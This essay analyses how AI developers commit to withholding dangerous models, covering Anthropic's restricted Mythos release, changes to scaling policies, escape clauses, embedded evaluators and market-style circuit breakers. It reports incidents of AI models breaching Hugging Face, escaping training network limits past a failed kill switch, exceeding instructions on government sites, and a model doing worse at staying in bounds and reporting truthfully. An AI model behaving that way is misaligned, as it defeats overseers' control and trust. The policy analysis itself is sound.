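Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic worried attackers would use the model before software makers could test their products against it. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They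 could use the model only for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in their systems. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes independently about AI, said the restriction sounded necessary.

Anthropic covered up to $100 million of the partners' use. After that, it planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The restriction therefore postponed much of the revenue from Mythos but didn't rule it out.

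Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

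Finding a flaw protects people only once the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Still, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model. But the number of flaws found can't show how many attacks the delay prevented.

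9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised on 2 June to offer models of this class to all customers within weeks. An unofficial site, mythos.one, dates the public release of the first one, Fable 5, to 9 June, which would mean that the partners had exclusive access for nine weeks. Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, while trusted partners could use a version with fewer restrictions, called Mythos 5. The US government later ordered that access to both be suspended. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

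### Was nine weeks long enough?

Landolt and colleagues built a model to estimate how long a head start a developer should give defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code to exploit it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and send out a repair, and then wait for users to install it. If both get a better AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still finishes first because an attack takes fewer steps. Holding the AI model back from everyone doesn't help either, because defenders then gain nothing. In the simulation, giving defenders a head start cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

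For Mythos, the best head start was about 12 weeks with one flaw to repair and 24 weeks with two. Nine weeks would be shorter than either. But the simulated attackers get the model's full abilities on the day of public release, whereas Fable 5 had safeguards, so a shorter head start may have been reasonable. The estimates of each AI model's abilities are also uncertain, because they came from a panel of AI-generated experts rather than from measurements of real attacks and repairs.

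The best length for a head start also depends on how much the developer loses with each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues assumed a loss of 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from exploiting one unrepaired flaw for a week. With a 24-week head start, the developer then loses 1.2 and defenders gain 3.48. If the developer lost 0.15 a week, its total loss would be 3.6, and 24 weeks would be worse than releasing the model to everyone at once, though a shorter head start might still be worthwhile. The simulated developer also counts the defenders' benefit as its own, while a company that cared only about profit would release sooner.

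A restricted release protects defenders only while attackers lack an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic estimated that other companies would have such models between December 2026 and June 2027, and that some might release them without safeguards.

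## Can a developer bind itself in advance to hold back a model?

Anthropic decided how long to restrict Claude Mythos while its rivals were catching up. With a pre-commitment, a developer settles such questions before it knows which rival will be close behind or how much a delay will hurt it. People who write a rule two years ahead have no launch date to meet. Staff who later find a problem can point to the rule, whereas the testers who doubted OpenAI's GPT-4o update had only their impressions. Rivals also have less reason to rush if they believe the promise.

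A developer can promise in advance to hold back a model, but it can usually rewrite its own rule later. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The plan works because the crew have orders to ignore him when he begs to be untied. With most AI developers' promises, nobody has the power to stop the company from backing out.

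### What makes a promise believable

A promise to hold back a model is more credible if:

- it names a clear condition, so that people can agree on when it applies
- outsiders would notice a breach
- breaking it costs the developer something
- someone other than the developer can enforce it.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Developer A gets 12 by releasing while B waits, and 10 if both wait. Even if A is certain that B will wait, a promise to wait changes A's choice only if breaking it would reduce A's payoff by more than 2.

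A developer that breaks its commitment could be fined or lose customers or staff. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that rivals then take more interest in the practice. Competition for staff could also hurt a company that breaks its word. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August 2026 pause. Neither man gave figures, and Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the company that others copy.

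### Four promises, 2018 to 2025

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. A company in a race has a strong incentive to doubt that its rival is both ahead and trustworthy, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

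Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was easier to check. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy tied this promise to capability thresholds and regular tests.

A year later Anthropic (2026) listed its lapses on the policy's web page. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The change was reasonable, given how deadlines seem to affect drug reviews. But Anthropic itself judged how serious its breach was and then relaxed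 the rule it had broken.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, and four more joined later. Each company was to set its own thresholds and publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 companies with published policies that December. On that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories were ten months late. The breach was public, but the Seoul commitments contained no penalty for it. Nine of the 12 policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

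In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

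| Promise | When it applies | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Very little, since OpenAI judges the rival |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Safeguards lag behind the model's abilities | Published thresholds and test results |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A company can't keep risk below its own threshold | Whether the company has published a framework |
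| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A model reaches a "high" or "critical" capability level | Test results, and any announced use of the exception |

California may now be able to enforce such commitments. METR notes that the state's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But each developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it.

### What Anthropic promises now

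In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

People disagreed about how much had changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone who worked on the policy, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. In earlier versions, the company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic replied in the essay's comments that the old text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a "massive" change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but credited it with doing so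 openly rather than quietly breaking them later.

The critic's argument is stronger where rivals are concerned. A rival deciding whether to wait needs to know what Anthropic will do under pressure, and a warning that Anthropic may change its mind is little help. The timing also weakens Anthropic's case, because the company withdrew the promise when it only expected to want to break it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, Anthropic explains that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

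Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It remains free to pause and promises to "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but its firmer promises depend on what its competitors do. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, and the last row covers the case they leave out.

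| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as the lead lasts |
| All competitors with similar models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
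| Competitors are close and some have weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Race pressure is strongest in the last situation. A promise to wait is easiest to keep when a developer has a long lead or careful rivals, and Anthropic still promises to delay in those cases.

### Moving the threshold

The first two promises apply only once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a measure of AI development that would have grown ninefold in a year instead grows 81-fold (9 × 9), because two years of progress fit into one.

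In April the company compared this doubled rate only with the rate it would expect without much help from AI. By July it also required double the fastest rate it had seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate is nine times a year but the fastest past rate was 12 times, the threshold rises from 81 times a year to 144. There is a good argument for the change, since a company shouldn't mistake an ordinary fast year for the effect of automation. But the change also made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the date that Anthropic's next risk report covers.

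In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on the 10th that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear when a promise about "highly capable" models begins to apply. The news digest *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026) reported that the company had also warned investors in an earlier filing that it might rewrite the policy.

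Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a rival could learn that a promise has been dropped only on the day it ends. If changes that weaken the policy took effect only, say, 90 days after publication, critics would have time to object, and a rival would know that the promise would hold for at least that long.

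Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary. They show that a developer can slow down without having promised to, but a rival could not have counted on Anthropic doing so.

Investors don't seem to have penalized Anthropic much for breaking its promise. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November, nine months after dropping its commitment, and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever. The day before the sale, critics published a statement about the company's risk-taking, which now has over 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Nobody can know what the shares would have fetched if Anthropic had kept the old policy, and some investors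 may have preferred the new one.

### OpenAI's framework and the two conclusions of August 2026

OpenAI has also moved from fixed limits towards judgement. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, it could deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing only those at "high" or lower. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the "high" level needs them before deployment, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. According to Axios, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document again because much of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

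That month, the two companies reached different conclusions about their models within days of each other. The table is based on two Axios reports, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and a later one on OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Astra, not yet released | Mythos 5, and an internal model called Model 2 |
| Main finding | It could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capability | The risk from misaligned models had risen from "very low" to "low" |
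| Action | It slowed Astra's release and paused some other work | It had no plan to release Model 2 but did not slow development broadly |
| Reason | Capabilities might be outrunning safety work | Its safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary |

The contrast shows how much a decision depends on whether the developer has to prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Suppose tests leave a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A developer that stops unless it can get that chance below 5 per cent will stop, while one that stops only when the danger is more likely than not will carry on with the same evidence. The contrast doesn't show that one company was more careful, because the companies were assessing different models and different dangers.

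Anthropic also gave up less by holding back Model 2 than it may seem. It told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and its staff were already using this one heavily for coding and generating data. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. If the main danger is that AI will speed up AI research, keeping the stronger model inside the company does little to reduce it.

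Anthropic's conclusion rested on its safeguards, and one of them had recently failed. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company deserves credit for publishing this, but a promise that depends on safeguards also depends on checking that they are running.

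The conditions in both frameworks also become harder to apply as models improve. Anthropic admitted that it was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. When a test stops distinguishing between models, executives have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold while under the pressure that the rule was meant to protect them from.

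### Do escape clauses help or hurt?

An escape clause releases a developer from its promise to hold back a model if a rival goes ahead. The usual defence of such clauses is also Anthropic's reason for giving up its unconditional promise. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to study the most advanced models. A developer that foresees this may refuse to make an unconditional promise, but with an escape clause it can at least promise to hold back while its rivals do.

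One developer's lapse may spread to others. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of abandoning their safeguards in a given year for reasons of their own. The chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent. If the others all then use their escape clauses, each developer's chance of abandoning its safeguards rises from 10 to about 41 per cent.

An escape clause also makes each developer quicker to release when it suspects the other will. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma, that breaking a promise to wait lowers A's payoff by 3. If the promise is unconditional, releasing gives A 9 if B waits and 1 if B releases too. Waiting gives A 10 or 0 in the same two cases, so A should wait if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to wait. An escape clause removes the penalty if B also releases, so releasing gives A 9 or 4. A should then wait only if it thinks B is at least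 80 per cent likely to wait.

| Promise | How sure A must be that B will wait |
|---|---|
| None | No level of certainty is enough |
| Unconditional, costing 3 to break | 50% |
| With an escape clause, costing 3 to break | 80% |

In this example, either promise is better than none, and the unconditional one is less vulnerable to rumours. But it leaves A worse off if B really does release. A then gets 0 by keeping its word or 1 by breaking it, compared with 4 under an escape clause. The main question is whether developers would make and keep unconditional promises. Anthropic made one in 2023 and withdrew it within two and a half years, which supports the case for escape clauses. On the other side, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work in August 2026 and stayed in the race.

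The wording of the clause can limit the damage. OpenAI's 2025 exception requires it to confirm the rival's lapse, which rules out acting on a rumour, and to announce the change, which lets others check its reasons. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet this last requirement. If other developers had the same clause, the least careful of them would set the level for all, which is what Anthropic fears from pausing alone. A clause that allowed only a small, temporary reduction would prevent most of this weakening.

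### Evaluators inside the company

A rival can't rely on a developer's promise without a way to tell whether the developer is keeping it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not its rivals did, and by November the company had begun working with them.

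Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the terms of a review matter. Anthropic had engaged METR for the first before announcing its new arrangements. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers had to trust the reviewers on both points.

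For the second review, Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, three days after Anthropic had told investors that no current model had crossed its threshold for AI research. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold. This sequence doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind, since Anthropic had already said it might meet the threshold soon.

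A developer's right to suppress findings can undo much of the benefit of having an evaluator. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is keeping its promise, and an evaluator inside A would catch a breach 80 per cent of the time. If the evaluator reports no breach, B's estimate rises to 88 per cent, well above the two-thirds B needs to wait in the first example of the two developers. If A can suppress three-quarters of the findings of a breach, a lack of reported breaches raises B's estimate only to 65 per cent, just below that threshold.

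Evaluators can report a breach but can't stop one, and they depend on staff being willing to talk to them. Suppose a developer fires a researcher after the researcher talks to an evaluator. The developer says the researcher revealed confidential information, and the researcher says answering the evaluator's questions was part of the job.

Outsiders couldn't settle which account was right without seeing what the researcher shared and what the rules allowed. A company has legitimate secrets, and giving an evaluator access doesn't mean every employee may share anything with it. But if staff can't tell in advance what they may say to an evaluator, the cautious ones will say little, even if the developer only ever dismisses people for good reason. An agreement that lists what staff may share, and gives the evaluator a say in any dispute about it, would make them less afraid to speak.

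Anthropic's policy includes some protections of this kind. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Between April and July, however, it stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Over the same months, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside management, the power to approve outside reviewers and request reviews.

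### Taking the choice away

A developer could make its promise more credible by giving up the power to break it. Nuclear strategists have long considered this idea for threats, because a threat to retaliate is easier to believe if no leader has to survive and decide to carry it out. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If the system detected one and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

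In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing. They gave British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. Each respondent read a randomly chosen version of the warning. In some versions, Russia explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, either through an automated system or by human decision. In another, the threat was ambiguous.

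Respondents found explicit threats, automated or not, more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples gave some evidence, though inconsistent, that automating an explicit threat made it even more credible or effective. The public, but not the politicians, also thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased their support for military spending. The experiments measured beliefs about an imagined crisis, not what a government would do in a real one. Still, they suggest that removing human discretion can make a commitment both more convincing and more frightening, because nobody can call it off.

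Removing discretion is safer for a promise to hold back a model than for a nuclear threat, because a mistake does less harm. A false alarm could cause an automated nuclear system to start a war, while a developer that stops training after a false alarm loses some time and perhaps some customers. Still, a rule written years earlier might block an urgent security repair, or hold back a careful developer while a careless one takes the lead. A developer could reduce the first risk by exempting repairs from the rule, but the second remains as long as its rivals have made no similar promise.

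## How should a circuit breaker be triggered and lifted?

Even with a promise to hold back a model, someone must still decide in the middle of a race when to act on it. A circuit breaker settles more of that decision in advance. Its designer must choose a trigger for stopping work and a reset condition, which is what someone must show before the work can resume.

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with circuit breakers. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady recommended trading halts to give investors time to take in the news and buyers time to appear. American exchanges introduced them a year later.

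### How Wall Street chose its triggers

The original rule halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, which was then about 12 per cent, and for two hours if it fell 400. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the lower trigger to 350 points, but the index had more than tripled, so a fall of about 4.5 per cent was enough to trigger a halt. On 27 October they halted trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, prices fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which hit the upper trigger and closed the market early. The exchanges then switched from points to percentages and set the lowest trigger at 10 per cent.

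That trigger was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Regulators lowered the triggers again.

Since 2013 the rule has used the S&P 500, a broader index. Trading stops across the country for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. After 3.25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close, only the 20 per cent trigger applies.

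The 7 per cent trigger stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of Covid-19. The index ended those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent, so it fell further after three of the four halts but never reached the 13 per cent trigger. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed trading without doing harm. However, the group's members run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

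### China's four days

China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 per cent move in the index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for only about 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

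China's triggers were much closer together than the American ones. If an index closes at 100, China's first halt comes at 95, and a further fall of just 2.1 per cent, to 93, closes the market. In the United States the first halt comes at 93, and the index has to fall another 6.5 per cent, to 87, before the second. So when trading resumed after the first halt, Chinese investors who wanted to sell knew they might have only minutes to do it.

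The regulator said the rule was not the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect", meaning that traders rush to sell as a halt approaches and so trigger it. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about the economy and the upcoming end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders.

### Does a known trigger attract the thing it is meant to stop?

Suppose an investor owns a share worth 95 and expects it to recover to 96 by the end of the day. She has to repay a loan that afternoon, so a halt that kept her from selling would cost her 10. Waiting gains her only 1 if trading continues, so she should sell at once if she thinks the chance of a halt is above 1 in 11. Her sale pushes the price a little closer to the trigger, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else.

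Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) model this problem mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. They can't trade during a halt and might go bankrupt if prices fell further, so they sell shares to pay down their debts before it starts. More pessimistic investors have to buy those shares, and will only do so at a lower price. The circuit breaker therefore makes prices lower and more volatile, which makes them more likely to reach the trigger than they would be without it. This effect gets stronger as prices approach the trigger.

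The evidence for a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where the exchange capped each share's daily movement at 7 per cent. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then traded again. The results may differ because being locked out for five minutes is much less alarming than being locked out for the day. March 2020 is a poor test because on three of the four days with halts, prices fell 7 per cent within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the halt.

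### OpenAI stops work in July and August

OpenAI's first stop of 2026 came after its models breached Hugging Face in July while the company was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code. Staff then examined each project separately, and some projects restarted under the new controls while others needed further changes.

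When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, it said that it had made these decisions itself and regularly briefed its Safety and Security Committee on them. It also shut down and encrypted an unreleased research model that had taken part in the breach. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

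The restrictions on Astra in August had a different kind of trigger, because nothing had gone wrong with that model. Based on a few days of tests and on experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Work that met them continued under closer monitoring. Each paused activity could restart once it met the requirements, but OpenAI set no date. Sam Altman said the company needed "a little longer" before release, "but hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

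OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It has not published the exact dates, so this pause may have begun before the restrictions on Astra. Smaller-scale work continued afterwards, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

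It is unclear what triggered the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as a pause after the Hugging Face breach to make the training systems more secure. But according to Fortune, the company had told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and had also cited Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research. A rival trying to predict OpenAI's next pause would not know which of these factors had mattered most.

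The largest run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had introduced its new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the "critical" threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restricted the model 25 days before it was confident that the model was dangerous. A rule that required proof before any restriction would have let the riskier work continue for most of August.

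### A second escape in September

On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside service. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, staff began reviewing it three minutes later, and they ended the training run after two and a half hours, according to 吴's (2026) report for China's state television, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*.

OpenAI had adopted a rule for such cases in August. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule covered the September alarm, they should have paused the model within about 48 minutes of the escape. They may have restricted it before they ended the run, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training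 after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed. A circuit breaker needs a working switch as well as a good trigger. Exchanges have an advantage here because the equipment they halt isn't trying to complete a task.

OpenAI then widened the stop to the training and testing of its newest models and to any internal use of them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this decision to 25 September, five days after the escape. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. ChatGPT and the service that other companies use to run OpenAI's models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026). Instead of restarting the run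 in which the escape had happened, OpenAI decided to begin a new one with more measures against such behaviour.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. To test its defences, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the agents found previously unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October. Internal use of the most advanced models also resumed, but OpenAI barred internet access during their training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

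### GPT-6.1 Astra misses the bar

While training was still stopped, OpenAI separately delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September it said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the limits of a task and one on reporting truthfully what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

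Researchers had raised concerns about the model, as some testers had before the 2025 GPT-4o update. This time the test results supported those concerns, which made the decision easier.

Customers still had several new models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

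News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, whereas Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release the model. The difference matters because a delayed model can come back once it passes the tests it failed, while a cancelled one needs no reset condition, since a different model will take its place. OpenAI did not announce a date for trying again or a score the model would have to reach.

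### When outsiders found out

Traders learn of a trading halt immediately and know when it will end, but the public often learned of OpenAI's decisions later, as the table shows.

| Decision | Public learned of the stop | Work resumed | Public learned of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research halt after the July breach | In outline on 21 July, in detail on 18 August | Project by project | 18 August |
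| Restrictions on Astra | 7 August | As each activity met the new requirements | 18 August, in part |
| Two-week training pause | 18 August | Before 18 August | 18 August |
| Hold on the largest training run | 18 August | 28 August | 1 September |
| September stop | 25 September | 1 October | 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No date announced | Not applicable |

OpenAI had good reasons for some of these delays. Describing a weakness before fixing it could help an attacker, and the company needed time to find out what happened in July. Those reasons are weaker for delaying the announcement of a restart. For 22 days in October, a rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold. A rival that discovers such a gap will probably trust the next announcement less, and a pause does little to ease the pressure of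 a race if others can't tell whether it is still in force.

### Numbers or judgement

A numerical trigger cuts short the argument about whether to stop, but the number can be wrong, as it was in 1997 and 2010, and someone has to keep it up to date. This is harder for AI developers than it was for the exchanges in 1997, because AI models soon become too capable for the tests to measure.

Exchanges also have a more independent trigger than AI developers do. Thousands of buyers and sellers set the level of the S&P 500, and anyone can look it up. A developer chooses, runs and interprets its own tests, so even a numerical trigger based on them depends partly on the developer's judgment.

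Running more tests also makes it more likely that a new model will look worse by chance. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally safe predecessor on 20 safety tests, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of making the new model look worse. A rule that stopped the launch after one bad result would stop 64 per cent of such models. A rule that required two bad results would stop 26 per cent, or only 2 per cent if the developer ran five tests instead of 20. GPT-6.1 Astra's two poor results are therefore stronger evidence that it is less safe than its predecessor if OpenAI ran few comparisons or if the model did much worse on them. A developer can account for this by choosing, before it sees any results, which tests count and how large a drop should stop a launch.

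Judgement lets people respond to things that no test covers. The July breach would probably not have triggered a purely numerical rule written in 2023, since the models broke out of a test that OpenAI was using to measure their hacking skill. But judgement also lets companies react differently to similar events. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which its models had escaped their test environments. Anthropic froze the settings of some training environments and suspended non-essential training. Axios reported in August that Anthropic did not think it needed a pause like OpenAI's.

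An event can be nearly as clear a trigger as a number. A developer could promise to stop the relevant training whenever one of its models gains unauthorised access to an outside system. Such a rule leaves less to argue about than "cannot rule out critical capability", and the developer does not control all the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July breach on its own systems. But an event trigger works only after something has gone wrong, so a developer would still need a trigger based on ability, like the one OpenAI applied to Astra.

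### Testing less near the line

A developer approaching a known threshold has a motive similar to an investor's near a trading halt. It may hurry to release a model before the next round of tests, or stop training just short of the threshold. It may also test less thoroughly, which could make the model appear to be below the threshold. Investors don't have this option, because they can't change a market index by measuring it carelessly.

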